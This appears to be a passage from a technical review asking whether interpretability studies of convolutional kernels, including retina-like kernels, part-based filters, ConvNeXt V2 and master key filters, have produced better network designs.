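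After 50 rounds of training on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 76.17% to 76.74% for ConvNeXt Tiny, from 76.06% to 76.40% for HorNet Tiny and from 64.00% to 66.34% for a ConvMixer with 9×9 kernels. The ConvMixer gained less with only positive centres (64.78%) or with γ drawn from the full range between 0 and 1 (65.20%). On CIFAR-10, the method gave little or no improvement. The researchers suggest that networks don't learn such kernels from this dataset because its images are small and it has only ten categories.

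The gain may not come from the kernels' similarity to the retina. In Trockman and colleagues' experiments, smooth random blobs raised ConvNeXt Tiny's accuracy by 1.12 points, about twice the gain Babaiee and colleagues got from retina-like kernels after the same number of training rounds. The two groups trained separately, but their ordinary networks scored almost the same. Babaiee and colleagues report only short training runs, and Trockman's group found that longer training removed most of the benefit. Babaiee's group did not tune the method and says that improving accuracy was not the paper's main aim.

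### Training filters to represent object parts

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) changed how a network is trained to make it easier to understand, accepting that this might reduce its accuracy. They wanted each filter in the last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without using labels for the parts.

For each filter, they added a penalty to the training objective. It compares the filter's output, an n×n map, with n² + 1 templates. There is one template for each position where the part might be, and one for images that don't contain the part. In the template for a part at position μ, the value at each position is

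$$t = \tau\,\max\!\left(1 - \frac{4d}{n},\ -1\right),$$

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from μ and τ is a small constant. On a 14×14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from μ, negative beyond that and at its lowest from seven steps onwards. The template for images without the part is negative everywhere.

If x is a filter's output map and T is a template, the penalty is

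$$\mathrm{Loss} = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(x,T)\,\log\frac{p(x,T)}{p(x)\,p(T)} .$$

The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates. It is low when each map clearly matches a single template, which happens when the filter responds in one place on images of its own category and stays inactive on others. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on its strongest response and sets negative results to zero, so activity far from the peak does not reach the next layer.

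The researchers measured how often the image region that most activated a filter overlapped with a labelled part, such as a head or leg. In networks trained to recognise a single kind of animal, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet.

The cost in accuracy depended on the task:

| Network and task | Ordinary | With part filters |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one animal against all other images | 95.40% | 93.93% |
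| VGG-16, one animal against all other images | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| VGG-16, six animals | 89.71% | 91.60% |
| VGG-M, six animals | 81.93% | 88.03% |

With part filters, VGG-16's error rate at recognising one animal more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%. When networks had to recognise six animals, those with part filters were more accurate than ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training makes the rest of the training easier. But the networks with part filters also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain part of the accuracy gain.

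*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the work, reports a second drawback. In bird recognition, networks with part filters were usually more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than ordinary ones, which the researchers attribute to the filters ignoring texture. They also tested dropping the penalty and keeping only the step that removes activity far from the peak. In VGG-16, the filters' positions on the animal were as stable as with the full method, but only 37% of a filter's activity was near its peak, compared with 57% with the penalty.

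The method makes channels easier to label, which would help in interpreting the kernels between them. However, it does not constrain the kernels, and the researchers did not examine them. They also left out residual networks, because connections that skip layers mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

### The 2021 verdict and later cases

In *Weight Banding* (2021), the Circuits researchers noted that early researchers such as Zeiler and Fergus had expected understanding networks to lead to better ones, but wrote that "it's unclear whether there have yet been any significant successes in doing this". They took this as a sign of serious limits in their own work. They also saw a missed opportunity, because more researchers would probably take up interpretability if it helped them build better networks.

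Zeiler and Fergus's improvement and the concatenated ReLU both predate this remark, so the doubt must be about their significance. The 2022 and 2024 cases do not resolve that doubt, because starting from better kernels mostly speeds up training and VGNetG mainly reduces the number of weights.

ConvNeXt V2, from 2023, is a stronger candidate. Its designers found that many channels in the original ConvNeXt produced redundant activations, so they added a normalization step that makes channels compete. Babaiee and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.0% for the Tiny version and from 84.3% to 85.8% for the Large one. The designers also changed the pre-training, so the gains can't be attributed to the new step alone. The fault they found was again in activations, not weights.

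Studies of kernels contributed little to the design of the original ConvNeXt. According to Lindeberg and colleagues, it is a modernised residual network with refinements inspired by vision transformers. Vision transformers also inspired the return of large kernels to convolutional networks, which gave Trockman and Babaiee large kernels to study.

In 2025, Babaiee and colleagues trained networks with eight frozen master key filters that performed nearly as well as ordinary networks, and much better on some small datasets. This gain on small datasets is the clearest practical benefit so far from studying the shapes of hidden kernels. On large datasets, the benefit is small. Depthwise kernels make up only a little over 1% of the weights in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which has 6,624 of these kernels with 49 weights each, or about 325,000 of its roughly 28 million weights. The researchers say they were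 not trying to reduce the number of weights or the amount of computation.

Lindeberg and colleagues used the eight shapes to suggest changes that designers could test. One is to add a ninth. Two of the eight shapes compare a position with its left and right neighbours and are roughly (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (1, −2, 1), which measures how sharply brightness bends along a row. The vertical shapes do the same for columns. Measuring how brightness bends along a diagonal also requires a kernel such as

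$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which none of the eight shapes resembles. A network might not need it, because a horizontal difference in one layer followed by a vertical difference in the next has a similar effect.

The researchers also suggest changes to networks that build their kernels from derivatives of Gaussians. Most such networks use one amount of blur per layer, but the eight shapes fall into two groups with different amounts, so they propose using two. They also propose adding a plain blur and a sharpening kernel to networks that lack them. When they let a network learn the widths of its kernels, the widths of the plain blurs varied much more than those of the other shapes, which suggests that layers benefit from different amounts of blur. They have not tested the ninth kernel or the proposals for Gaussian-derivative networks.

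All these changes rely on the shapes or statistics of kernels, and none requires knowing what a particular kernel does. The Sokoban network is an exception. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out that its recurrent kernels extended planned routes too weakly for large boards, so they strengthened those kernels. This repaired a finished network and did not produce a new design.
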